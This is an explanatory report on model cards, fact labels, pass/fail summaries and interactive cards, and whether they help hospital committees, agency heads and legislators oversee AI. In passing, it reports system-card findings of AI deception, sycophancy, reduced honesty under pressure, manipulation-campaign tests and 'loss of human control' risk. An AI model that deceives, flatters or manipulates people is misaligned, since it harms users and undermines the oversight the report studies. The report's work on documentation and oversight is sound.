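# Visual summaries of AI model documentation for non-technical decision-makers, and whether they improve oversight

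## What is model documentation, and what must a decision-maker decide from it?

Model documentation is any written account of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model is for, how its developers built it, how it performed in tests and where it fails. It can be a single page or as long as a book. Developers write most of it, mainly for readers trained in machine learning, as Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues observed in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). Many of the people who decide whether and how to use a model, such as hospital managers, heads of public agencies, executives and legislators, have no such training. For them, researchers and companies have proposed visual summaries, which shorten the documentation and present it through charts, colours, icons, grades or layout. Experiments are needed to find out whether these summaries help people keep a model's use in check. Because researchers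 count quite different outcomes as success, some definitions are needed to interpret their results.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day AI model as an architecture together with trained parameters. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output, and the parameters are the numbers in those calculations, which are set during training. An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. A hospital or an agency nearly always acquires a system, but the documentation it has may cover only the model.

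### Model cards and their relatives

The best-known short form is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted every released model to come with a record of one to two pages, with test results for separate groups of people. In one of their motivating examples, commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and researchers then found that these systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Such errors had come to light only after the models were in use and the people affected reported them. The model card template has nine parts, which they filled in for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

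| Part | Contents | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind; uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may alter performance | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
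| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the score at which the model answers "yes" | Four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for the training data, as far as the developer can disclose it | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and gender, with margins of uncertainty |
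| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life or health, safeguards | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps, advice on use, further tests needed | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

The smile detector also shows how a reader is meant to use results to make a decision. Many of the older men the model labelled as smiling were not, and it missed many real smiles among men overall. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might be a poor choice for a diverse group of people, and most useful where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out. Their intended readers included policymakers and organisations considering a purchase. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and recommended outside audits alongside it.

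System cards are longer than model cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as descriptions of the properties and risks of AI systems, and notes that the term is now a common label for the reports that leading AI companies publish with a new release. Companies often call the same kind of report a "model card", so the title doesn't reliably indicate the contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares several such documents from 2025. Google's report on Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 concentrates on which requests the model refuses and how well it withstands attempts to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 has the most extensive safety sections of these, which cover attacks that outside organisations staged to find weaknesses, assessments of biological risk, cybersecurity stress tests, and tests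 for deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user).

An impact assessment report is about a planned use of a system. The organisation that intends to use the system usually writes the report before launch, describing the system's purpose, the people it will affect, how it could harm them, the measures against those harms and the staff responsible. The same model can therefore have one model card and dozens of impact assessments.

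*Policy Cards* (2025) points out that model cards, system cards, and data cards (which cover the origin and composition of training data) describe how developers built or tested something but lack binding rules for its use. The decision-maker has to supply those rules.

### Three readers and their decisions

The first example is a hospital committee considering a tool that detects acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool can flag a scan that shows no bleeding (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, can hide both kinds of error. If 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, a tool that never flags anything is 95% accurate but clinically useless.

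The committee decides more than whether to buy the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A radiologist who spots a wrong output overrides it and changes the report. Clinical safety officers monitor trends in the errors. A governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails and reports the problem to the vendor. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (Yoo, Stroud and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for frontline clinicians, the model facts label, which covers intended uses, directions, warnings, how the tool works, and its validation and performance.

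A second reader heads a public agency and must decide whether to approve a model that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. Here a false positive is an honest claimant who faces an investigation or a late payment, and a false negative is an improper claim that the agency pays. The agency and the claimants weigh these errors differently. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about surveillance, where the people who run the system may care most about missed cases and the people under it about false alarms. The agency head can adopt the model, or restrict it to sorting claims for a caseworker and forbid automatic refusals. She can also order a monthly count of errors for each group of claimants, let caseworkers override a score, and withdraw the model if the count gets worse.

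The third is a legislator reading the system card of a general-purpose model, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. She sets rules for others rather than buying the model or overriding its outputs herself. She must decide whether public bodies may adopt the model, for which purposes the law should restrict it, what the developer must monitor and report, who must be able to override it, and which authority may order its withdrawal.

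The committee most needs the documentation to show how the model performs on patients like its own. The agency head needs error counts by group. The legislator needs to know which dangers were tested for, who tested for them, and what was not tested.

### Oversight, and what it is not

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under this definition, oversight consists of actions such as questioning, testing, restricting, monitoring, overriding or withdrawing a system, so a committee member who only reads a model card, however carefully, has not exercised oversight.

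Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between overseeing single outputs in real time, overseeing patterns across many cases, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. Readers of model documentation mostly do the slower kinds of oversight. To intervene, any overseer must both understand that something is wrong and have the power to act on it. A visual summary can help with understanding, but it cannot give a safety officer the authority to switch a tool off.

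Studies of documentation formats often measure preference or comprehension, which are easier to measure than oversight. *Preference* is whether readers like a format or find it clear. *Comprehension* is whether they can correctly answer questions about its contents, such as how many bleeds the tool would miss in 100 patients who have one. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a reader can like a chart and still misread it.

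*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, follows Lee and See in defining *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Reliance* is acting on a model's output, which an observer can record. Trust and reliance often differ. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it (Raees and Papangelis, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026), and people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, 2025). More trust is not always better. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment; what matters is whether trust changes with the evidence about a system's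 performance, and whether the person's action fits the risk of the task.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines appropriate reliance as accepting a correct prediction or correcting an incorrect one. Overreliance is failing to correct an incorrect prediction, and underreliance is failing to accept a correct one.

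### Measuring reliance

Many experiments measure reliance on a model by having participants decide a case alone, then see the model's advice and either keep or change their decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a version of this method by Schemmer and colleagues. Participants over-rely on the model if they switch from a right answer to wrong advice, and rely too much on themselves if they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. Researchers need the first answer because agreement with a model may only mean that the person would have reached the same conclusion, or made the same mistake, without it.

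Two percentages together show how well a person tells correct AI advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes their names from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how well people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person follows, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice that the person follows. A user who followed 85% of correct advice and 60% of incorrect advice would have a high hit rate, but the difference between the two rates would be only 25 percentage points. A perfect judge would score 100 on this difference, and someone who accepted everything, or tossed a coin, would score zero.

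Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and an organisation tries two new ways of presenting the model's performance.

| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Difference | Right decisions in 100 cases | Model errors stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 76 | 8 |
| Format A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 78 | 6 |
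| Format B | 85% | 50% | 35 points | 78 | 10 |

Both formats raise the number of right decisions from 76 to 78. Under format A, users follow the model more often, and because it is usually right, they gain more from its correct advice than they lose from its errors. Under format B, users are better at noticing its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that accuracy alone cannot separate the two, because the same gain can come from adopting correct advice more often or from better distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

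The difference between the formats becomes visible when the model performs worse than its documentation states, which is the situation oversight exists for. If the model is right only half the time, users make the right decision 62.5% of the time before the change, 60% with format A, and 67.5% with format B.

Readiness to follow a model can still be rational. *Beyond AI advice* notes that accepting advice freely can improve results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and an organisation that cares only about the average result might choose format A. That would not be better oversight, because whenever the second percentage rises, people accept more of the model's errors, whatever happens to the first.

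Decisions about adoption have the same structure. Suppose the hospital committee reviews ten tools, six that suit its patients and four that do not. It used to approve five of the suitable tools and two of the unsuitable ones, but after switching to a one-page visual summary, it approves all ten. It now accepts one more suitable tool, but it also accepts two more unsuitable ones and no longer rejects any.

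## Why are technical model reports hard for non-specialists to use?

Non-specialists may get little use from a model report because the words are unfamiliar, the report is too long to read, the developer left out what they need, or the figures measure something other than what they want to know. A visual summary can help with the first two problems by explaining words and shortening the text, but it can't supply results that the developer never published or that nobody has measured.

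### Vocabulary

Ordinary model cards suit technical readers and may be "largely inscrutable for laypeople", according to *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, December 2024), a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a US policy forum. The paper proposes a separate model card for policymakers. As an example, it quotes a few passages from the card that Meta published with Llama 3.1, a model that generates text, and rewrites them in plain language.

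| Subject | Meta's card | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | An auto-regressive language model with an optimised transformer architecture | Mathematical functions predict relationships between pieces of text, such as a pronoun and its noun, and the model uses these to predict the next words |
| Training data | About 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, up to December 2023 | Data downloaded from the internet before December 2023, with no manual monitoring by humans during training |
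| Later tuning | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with human feedback, to match human preferences for helpfulness and safety; over 25 million synthetic examples | A "honed version" that uses direct human feedback and computer-made examples |

An auto-regressive model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from those before it. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. Reinforcement learning with human feedback is further training towards answers that people prefer.

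The plain version is easier to read, but it also changes the content. A legislator probably loses little without the number of tokens, unless she is drafting a law that applies only above a certain scale of training. Omitting the purpose of the tuning is more serious. According to Meta's text, the developers tuned some versions of the model for helpfulness and safety. A public body choosing between the base version and a tuned one can't learn from the plain text that the difference has to do with safety. The plain version also adds a claim that isn't in the quoted passages of Meta's card: that no human monitored the training. A legislator could easily take this to mean that nobody at Meta supervised the training.

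Brooks and colleagues believe their wording gives policymakers enough to ask follow-up questions, but they report no test of this on policymakers. Their example shows that a card can be written more plainly, but it doesn't show that readers understand more or decide differently.

The full policy card would have at least six components: the model's purpose, the origin of its data, its performance before and after release, its known limitations, risks and biases, its effects on society, and comparable models from other countries. The template by Mitchell and colleagues has no equivalent of the last two or of performance after release. The effects on society would be much harder to fill in reliably. One of the paper's examples is how a model for mortgage loans might affect schools, and a developer could do little more than speculate about that.

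The proposal is all text, with no charts, colours or grades. Brooks and colleagues want authors to avoid jargon and to prefer terms defined in the October 2023 US executive order on AI. Yet their description of the performance section lists "accuracy, precision, recall, robustness, and fairness" without explaining them. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags. An agency head deciding on a fraud model would need exactly these two figures, so misunderstanding the terms would matter most in this section.

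Under the proposal, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write a general template. Each federal agency's chief AI officer would adapt it and could require a completed card for contracts. Companies would otherwise take part voluntarily.

### Length

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, has 212 pages and would take about seven hours to read at two minutes a page. The company's April 2026 card for Opus 4.7 had 232 pages, according to the blogger plzai's *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Not every developer writes at this length. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150-page document for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro.

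Few decision-makers need all 212 pages, but the ones they do need are hard to find. A hospital committee would want the two healthcare tests, which start on page 198, while an agency head would want the bias tests, which start on page 70. A legislator who wants to know who did the testing has to find the statement on page 13 that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

The card also covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block some high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Most public bodies would use Fable, but many of the results are for Mythos, because Anthropic tests that configuration to measure what the underlying model can do. Readers can find out which configuration each result describes, but they have to keep checking. Printing the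 configuration, the tester and the page number beside every result could solve this.

The card opens with a four-page executive summary, parts of which are clear to anyone. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent models, and that it has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. Other parts assume specialist knowledge. In a test of whether the model could run a campaign to influence people, the "helpful-only variant" scored within the range for a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold", and Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test "appears saturated". A legislator would have to know that a helpful-only variant is a version without safeguards, and that a saturated test is one where scores are already too high for it to measure differences. Anthropic's other reason, that the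 model was trying to influence simulated people rather than real ones, is clear without specialist knowledge.

More features don't necessarily make a long document easier to use. Hugging Face's *User Studies* tested model card formats with eight people in 2022, and most of them found an interactive card overwhelming.

Length is also a poor sign of how much a developer has disclosed. thezvi complained that Google and Anthropic both mentioned tests but withheld the results, even though Anthropic's report was 150 pages long. The 212-page card has less than a page on training data, which it describes as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Some further information may be in a separate file, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

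### Missing content

Brooks and colleagues give a second example, in which the model's card was plainly worded but incomplete. A 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in training data from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes large collections of captioned images. In September 2024, a model built on LAION data had over 1.04 million downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Its card included a warning that the data were "uncurated" and could lead to disturbing content, but it didn't mention the abuse material or link to the study.

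The card also left out how well LAION's filter for harmful images worked. In a check of 3,000 pairs of images and captions, the filter correctly tagged only four of twelve harmful ones. Twelve cases are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but the result was reason enough not to depend on the filter. A legislator could have understood every word of the card without learning about the danger. Both facts were public, so an editor who searched beyond the card could have added them.

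For tests of dangerous abilities, the missing facts are often known only to the developer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

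- the threat that the test concerns, with an example question
- how the testers built and graded the test
- which version of the model they tested, and how they drew out its best performance
- its scores, with their margins of uncertainty
- the scores of people, or another comparison
- the developer's conclusions, and which results would have changed them

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Information that appears only in another document doesn't count. A high score means the developer described the tests well, but the tests may still be bad and the model may still be dangerous.

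McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers sometimes claim their models score "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. Suppose a model answers 55% of questions about laboratory problems correctly, and the people who took the same test answered 40%. The result is hardly alarming if those people were first-year biology students, but if they had doctorates in virology, the model might be able to give advice that previously only a specialist could give. Under STREAM, a developer has to state how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's.

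Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available. The best-described test in OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The corresponding figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the reports contained an example question, a full account of how the testers had got the model to do its best, or a concrete statement of which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

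All three assessors helped write the standard, and they accept that others could reasonably disagree with some of their judgments. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports are older than the standard and the assessment covers only one kind of risk, so the scores can't be applied to 2026 reports.

Two of Reed and colleagues' cases show how much a designer could do without the developer's help. In one, Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human experts' scores from other publications, which any editor with enough time and knowledge could have done. The new chart showed that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

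In its report on o3, OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A chart of OpenAI's figures would have shown two bars of equal height, and readers would have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

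### Measures that answer a different question

Even a short, plain and complete report may contain the wrong measures for a decision. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians often found the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure in medical AI, hard to use. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

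AUC summarises a model's performance over all possible thresholds, whereas a hospital has to use one. Take the tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, and suppose it has an AUC of 0.88. Among 1,000 scans, 50 of which show bleeding, it could give either of these results:

| Threshold | Bleeds found | Bleeds missed | Clear scans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 5 | about 330 |
| High | about 32 | about 18 | 95 |

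The AUC is 0.88 in both rows. One of the clinicians made the same point with the same number, saying that a model with an AUC of 0.88 isn't good if the balance between the two kinds of error is wrong for the question at hand. Several participants would have preferred to see false positives and false negatives, although readers can misread error rates too. A designer can't work these out from the AUC alone, so the developer has to publish the error rates at particular thresholds.

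The clinicians also wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and which patients the developers had excluded, so they could judge whether their own patients resembled those in the data. Using a model on the wrong patients can do harm. Mingels and colleagues mention a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. It led to inadequate recommendations when used to guide the first treatment.

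All 16 participants looked at three documents about the same model: a model card, a model facts label, and a checklist for scientific articles called TRIPOD-AI. They wanted the model card least and liked the first page of the label most. But the label left out the size of the training data and the rules for excluding patients, which participants called essential. The checklist included both, in language that some found overwhelming.

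Participants also found that developers often wrote the limitations sections too vaguely. The AI experts explained that someone who builds models may not know enough medicine to recognise a dangerous use. Just demanding more disclosure from developers wouldn't help in such cases, because they would have to work out the warnings with clinicians.

These results describe the preferences of a small group. Eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, all from academic hospitals or a specialised institute. Everyone saw the documents in the same order. One document used bullet points, another continuous text and another a table, so participants may have been reacting to the style of writing as much as to the format.

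Another indication of whether readers can use technical results is whether they could produce them. Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, surveyed 30 technical and 19 clinical researchers in five European projects. Of the clinicians, 80% did not know how to do an error analysis, which examines where and how a model goes wrong. Eight of the 19 did not know about checking new data before use, and nine did not know how to test a model with inputs altered to fool it. The article says "most clinicians" lacked knowledge of these last two checks, but both figures are below half.

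These nineteen people already work on AI research, so they can't represent clinicians in general, who probably know less. A committee member needs to know whether somebody has done an error analysis and what it showed, but she doesn't need to do one herself. The technical group's answers are therefore more worrying, because a report can't include the results of an analysis that nobody did. A third of the group did an error analysis only when they had time or when the model performed badly, and just over half looked into the reasons for a model's mistakes only if time allowed. Chouvarda and colleagues note that these projects were developing research prototypes, so developers of finished products may be more thorough.

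Managers have other questions. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 55 people in and around hospitals in four European countries. One researcher said they would show a commercial director how much time a tool saves and how many more patients the hospital could treat as a result. That is a researcher's idea of what a director wants. The interviews were also about introducing AI in general, and the study formally analyzed only the 16 conducted by the German team. Still, none of the nine parts of a standard model card covers time saved. The developer may not know how much time a tool will save either. Goerss and colleagues report that in breast screening, AI can shorten the time a radiologist spends on each image but still increase the total workload, because someone has to check the additional false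 positives.

The remedy therefore depends on who is reading and what they want to know, and a redesigned report is only the first step for all three readers.

| Reader and need | Better layout of the existing report | More disclosure by the developer | New measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital committee: performance on patients like its own | Show the training population next to the hospital's own patients | Error rates at usable thresholds; which patients were left out | Run the tool on the hospital's recent scans |
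| Agency head: errors for each group of claimants | Turn published group results into counts | Results by group, if the developer has them | Count errors among the agency's own claims |
| Legislator: which dangers were tested, and by whom | List each test with its tester and the version of the model | Example questions, test conditions, withheld results | Have outside evaluators repeat or extend the tests |

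## What visual formats have been proposed, and what does each show?

Most proposals for making model documentation easier to read are fact labels, pass/fail summaries, interactive model cards or dashboards. Each draws on test results and a description of the model but leaves some of that material out. To judge a model from one of these displays, a decision-maker has to know how the results got there and what is missing.

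### Fact labels

A fact label answers the same questions in the same order each time, like the label on a packet of medicine. Yoo and colleagues designed one for heart patients to read on a phone, and made versions for two hypothetical tools. AF Watch uses a smartwatch to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. HP Index warns staff during an operation that a patient's blood pressure may fall. Each label has a summary screen with buttons that lead to seven others, which cover how the tool works, what the patient has to do, warnings, accuracy, limitations, whether the patient's clinician recommends it, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it.

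The accuracy screen for AF Watch puts the main performance figure, precision (or positive predictive value), into words as "correct predictions 84 out of 100 times". This means that 84 of every 100 alerts are right. The designers took the performance figures from similar real products. Readers have to click "read more" to see the AUC and the figures needed to work out missed cases and false alarms.

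Precision alone doesn't show how many cases a tool misses. Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch of this kind and 200 of them have atrial fibrillation:

| | Alerts | Correct alerts | Cases missed | Figure on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch A | 100 | 84 | 116 | 84 out of 100 |
| Watch B | 200 | 168 | 32 | 84 out of 100 |

The labels for Watch A and Watch B would look the same, even though Watch A misses more than half of the cases and Watch B misses about one in six. The figure also appears on the summary screen as "84% accuracy", but in the usual sense of the word both watches would be about 99% accurate, because most wearers are healthy and get no alert.

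The summary also includes the figure's source, a study of 400,000 patients. Precision depends only on the people who received an alert, who would number 4,000 at Watch A's rate. Still, three of the 18 patients who tried the labels said the size of the study increased their trust.

Most of the patients found the labels clear and well organised. Six thought the accuracy was high enough to trust, including one whose minimum was 75%. Four wanted to know more about false positives and false negatives, which the main figure on the screen only partly covers. Two would have preferred to have a doctor explain the tool rather than read about it. Some patients seemed to stop evaluating the tool once they saw that the FDA had cleared it. Yoo and colleagues did not measure trust with a questionnaire or observe real treatment decisions, so their results mainly concern what patients like and want to know.

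In *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) proposed a label for chatbots and other AI tools that people use for their mental health. They developed it in a committee of the American Psychiatric Association. Its eight sections consist of plain questions, such as whether the tool is suitable in a crisis, whether its answers could put someone in danger, and where a user should turn instead. A child of about 11 or 12 should be able to read the basic answers. Clinicians can open a second level with details of the model's design and the clinical studies.

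The developer writes the answers on the label, including how the model performed across studies, and can choose the measure. One developer could report how many users felt better and another how many suicidal messages the tool missed, so a clinician couldn't compare the two. The question of whether a clinician can see and override the tool's recommendations is on the second level, but anyone responsible for oversight would need the answer at the start.

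Moon and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want to publish unfavourable answers and may lack the knowledge to measure some risks. They filled in an example for an imaginary chatbot for people with schizophrenia, and they list testing with real readers as a next step.

The third example is closer to a technical record. In *SMART*, Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026) adapted the model card for medicine. Their template has seven sections: model details, intended use, data, inputs and outputs, performance, methods, and additional information such as risks and monitoring plans. Developers fill in the fields with a software package, which checks that the card has the right structure.

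The performance section separates results that the developer claims from results of an evaluation. Lohachab and colleagues illustrate the reason with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but independent researchers measured 0.63. A card with a single space for "AUC" would not show a hospital whether the figure came from Epic or from the independent researchers.

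Their sample card describes a model that predicts when chronic lung disease will get worse, with made-up values. It lists the developer's claimed AUC as 0.78 and marks the validated results as "pending". The card defines the patients as adults aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis and at least 12 months of records. The definition uses codes from OMOP, a shared standard for health data, so a hospital with records in that format could search for similar patients. Staff are to check the model every quarter and validate it again if the AUC falls below 0.72. A hospital committee could use both the patient definition and this threshold directly.

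SMART keeps most of the technical detail but explains little of it in plain language. The sample card gives the AUC alongside a Brier score and an expected calibration error, two measures of how well predicted risks match what happens. A committee member without statistical training would need help with these figures. Readers could also easily mistake the card's "validated" status for a statement that the model has been validated. A card becomes "validated" when a reviewer approves it, which must happen before publication. The sample card was published while the model's validated results were still pending.

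SMART also stores a digital fingerprint of each version of a card on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can secretly change. A hospital can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered the card since a given step, but not whether the original figures were correct. Lohachab and colleagues tested the record-keeping and its cost, and they note that nobody yet vouches independently for the validated results on a card.

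All three formats describe a tool or a model. The Impact Assessment Card instead presents a one-page assessment of a planned use.

### Pass/fail summaries

In July 2024, the software company SAS added a model card to its product for managing models. According to SAS's *A Nutrition Label for AI Models* (2024), the card opens with an overview that lets a decision-maker quickly see whether a model is ready for use, needs more work or needs replacing. SAS's descriptions of its own product are evidence of what the company intended, not of how executives use the card.

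The overview shows "Pass" or "Fail" for measures such as accuracy, performance on new data, fairness, and drift (a change in the data or in the model's performance over time). SAS expects executives to see from a large red "Fail" that something is wrong and hand the problem to the technical team, without needing to know what the measures mean.

Behind each verdict is a threshold. The software measures the model when the team trains it and again on later cases, compares the results with the thresholds, and presents them in ring-shaped charts. SAS's *Creating a Model Nutrition Label* urges teams to adjust the thresholds to their own use of the model. Parts of the display also depend on earlier work by the team:

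- To measure accuracy after launch, the team needs to know the true outcomes. The agency with the fraud model would have to find out which claims were really improper. Without those outcomes, the software can only report whether the incoming data have changed.
- Fairness results appear only if the team has chosen characteristics, such as age or sex, for which to check the model. The data used for monitoring must include them, as SAS points out, even if the model itself makes no use of them.
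- A box labelled "Limitations Documented" changes from "No" to "Yes" when someone fills in the limitations section.

The last of these shows how much a summary can leave out. Suppose the fraud model's developers wrote that they had never tested it on self-employed claimants. The agency head would see "Yes" in the overview, just as she would if they had written that the model had no known limitations. She would have to open the next section to find out which they wrote. A pass or fail also doesn't show how far the result was from the threshold, or who chose the threshold and why. A seal gives even less detail, because it usually combines everything into one mark.

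This design can prompt an executive who knows nothing about statistics to act when a model fails a check. But it gives her no reason to question a pass, even though a model can pass every check and still be wrong for the job she has in mind.

In July 2026, SAS extended the card to models that lack the performance results needed for the full version. According to SAS's *A Model Card for Every Model*, the lighter card still has an overview, a data summary and a section on intended use. If nobody has measured the model, an executive who usually looks for red won't find any on this card. The same release added an approval status ("awaiting approval", "approved", "rejected" or "retired"), which is closer to oversight than the ring charts are because it records a decision.

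### Interactive model cards

In an interactive model card, readers can test the model or see its results for a group they choose. Crisan and colleagues built a prototype for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in tone, which a company might use to sort customer reviews. One part of the page describes the model in a few bullet points, with technical details that readers can open. Another has charts of accuracy, precision and recall, with short explanations of how to read them.

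Readers can change the charts by selecting sentences that contain certain words, typing in their own sentences, or uploading a dataset. The software recalculates the results and redraws the charts. Some selections are ready-made, such as sentences that mention race, gender or military veterans. A warning appears if a group contains too few sentences for a reliable result.

With this freedom, readers no longer share one set of results, so two committee members could bring different charts of the same model to a meeting, both of them correct. When a reader types in a sentence, the software also treats the reader's own opinion of the sentence's tone as the right answer. A few such sentences can reveal a weakness but can't show how common it is. One expert whom Crisan and colleagues consulted insisted on keeping a standard card, with the interactive parts visibly separate from it.

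They interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics before building the prototype. All ten doubted that non-experts would understand an ordinary model card or know what to do with the information in it. Even experts could misread the charts. One thought the model performed well for a particular group, but changed their mind after noticing how few sentences the result was based on.

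Twenty analysts then tried the working version. They used machine learning models in their jobs but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each first read the existing Hugging Face card for the same model. After reading it, almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought the model sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the training data for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly were unsure of their answer.

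After a demonstration of the interactive card, 18 of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. They gave several reasons:

| What helped | Analysts, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Visual and interactive elements | 16 |
| Being able to add examples | 15 |
| Layout | 13 |
| Plainer language | 6 |

Five analysts found parts of the page confusing, and four felt overloaded, a much smaller share than in Hugging Face's test with eight people. The analysts appreciated the warnings, definitions and clearer layout, which a developer could add to an ordinary card without making it interactive.

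The card was less useful for questions about harm. Only four analysts said its ready-made examples on sensitive subjects could prompt discussion, and most preferred to type in their own. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical term that had nothing to do with discrimination. A third analyst took the charts for protected groups as a sign of progress, although such charts could equally show that a model fails one of those groups. Two analysts worried that more guidance on safety and ethics would make users feel safer than they should.

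Crisan and colleagues hoped to encourage "productive skepticism", an attitude between dismissing a model and trusting it too readily. Their interviews offer some support for the approach, since several analysts liked being able to check or dispute the model's answers. But everyone saw the ordinary card first and then had a researcher demonstrate the new one, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look and the researcher's help. Participants also never had to choose between a good and a bad model. They weren't typical executives either, since the study lists 11 of the 20 as having advanced or expert skills in machine learning or data science. The more useful finding for a legislator may be that even these participants had trouble working out what a model was for from an ordinary card.

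### Dashboards

A dashboard shows many results side by side, often for several models, and lets readers change the view. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents one for journalists, policy analysts and the public. Its Systemic Risk Index grades 18 models on the four large-scale dangers in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

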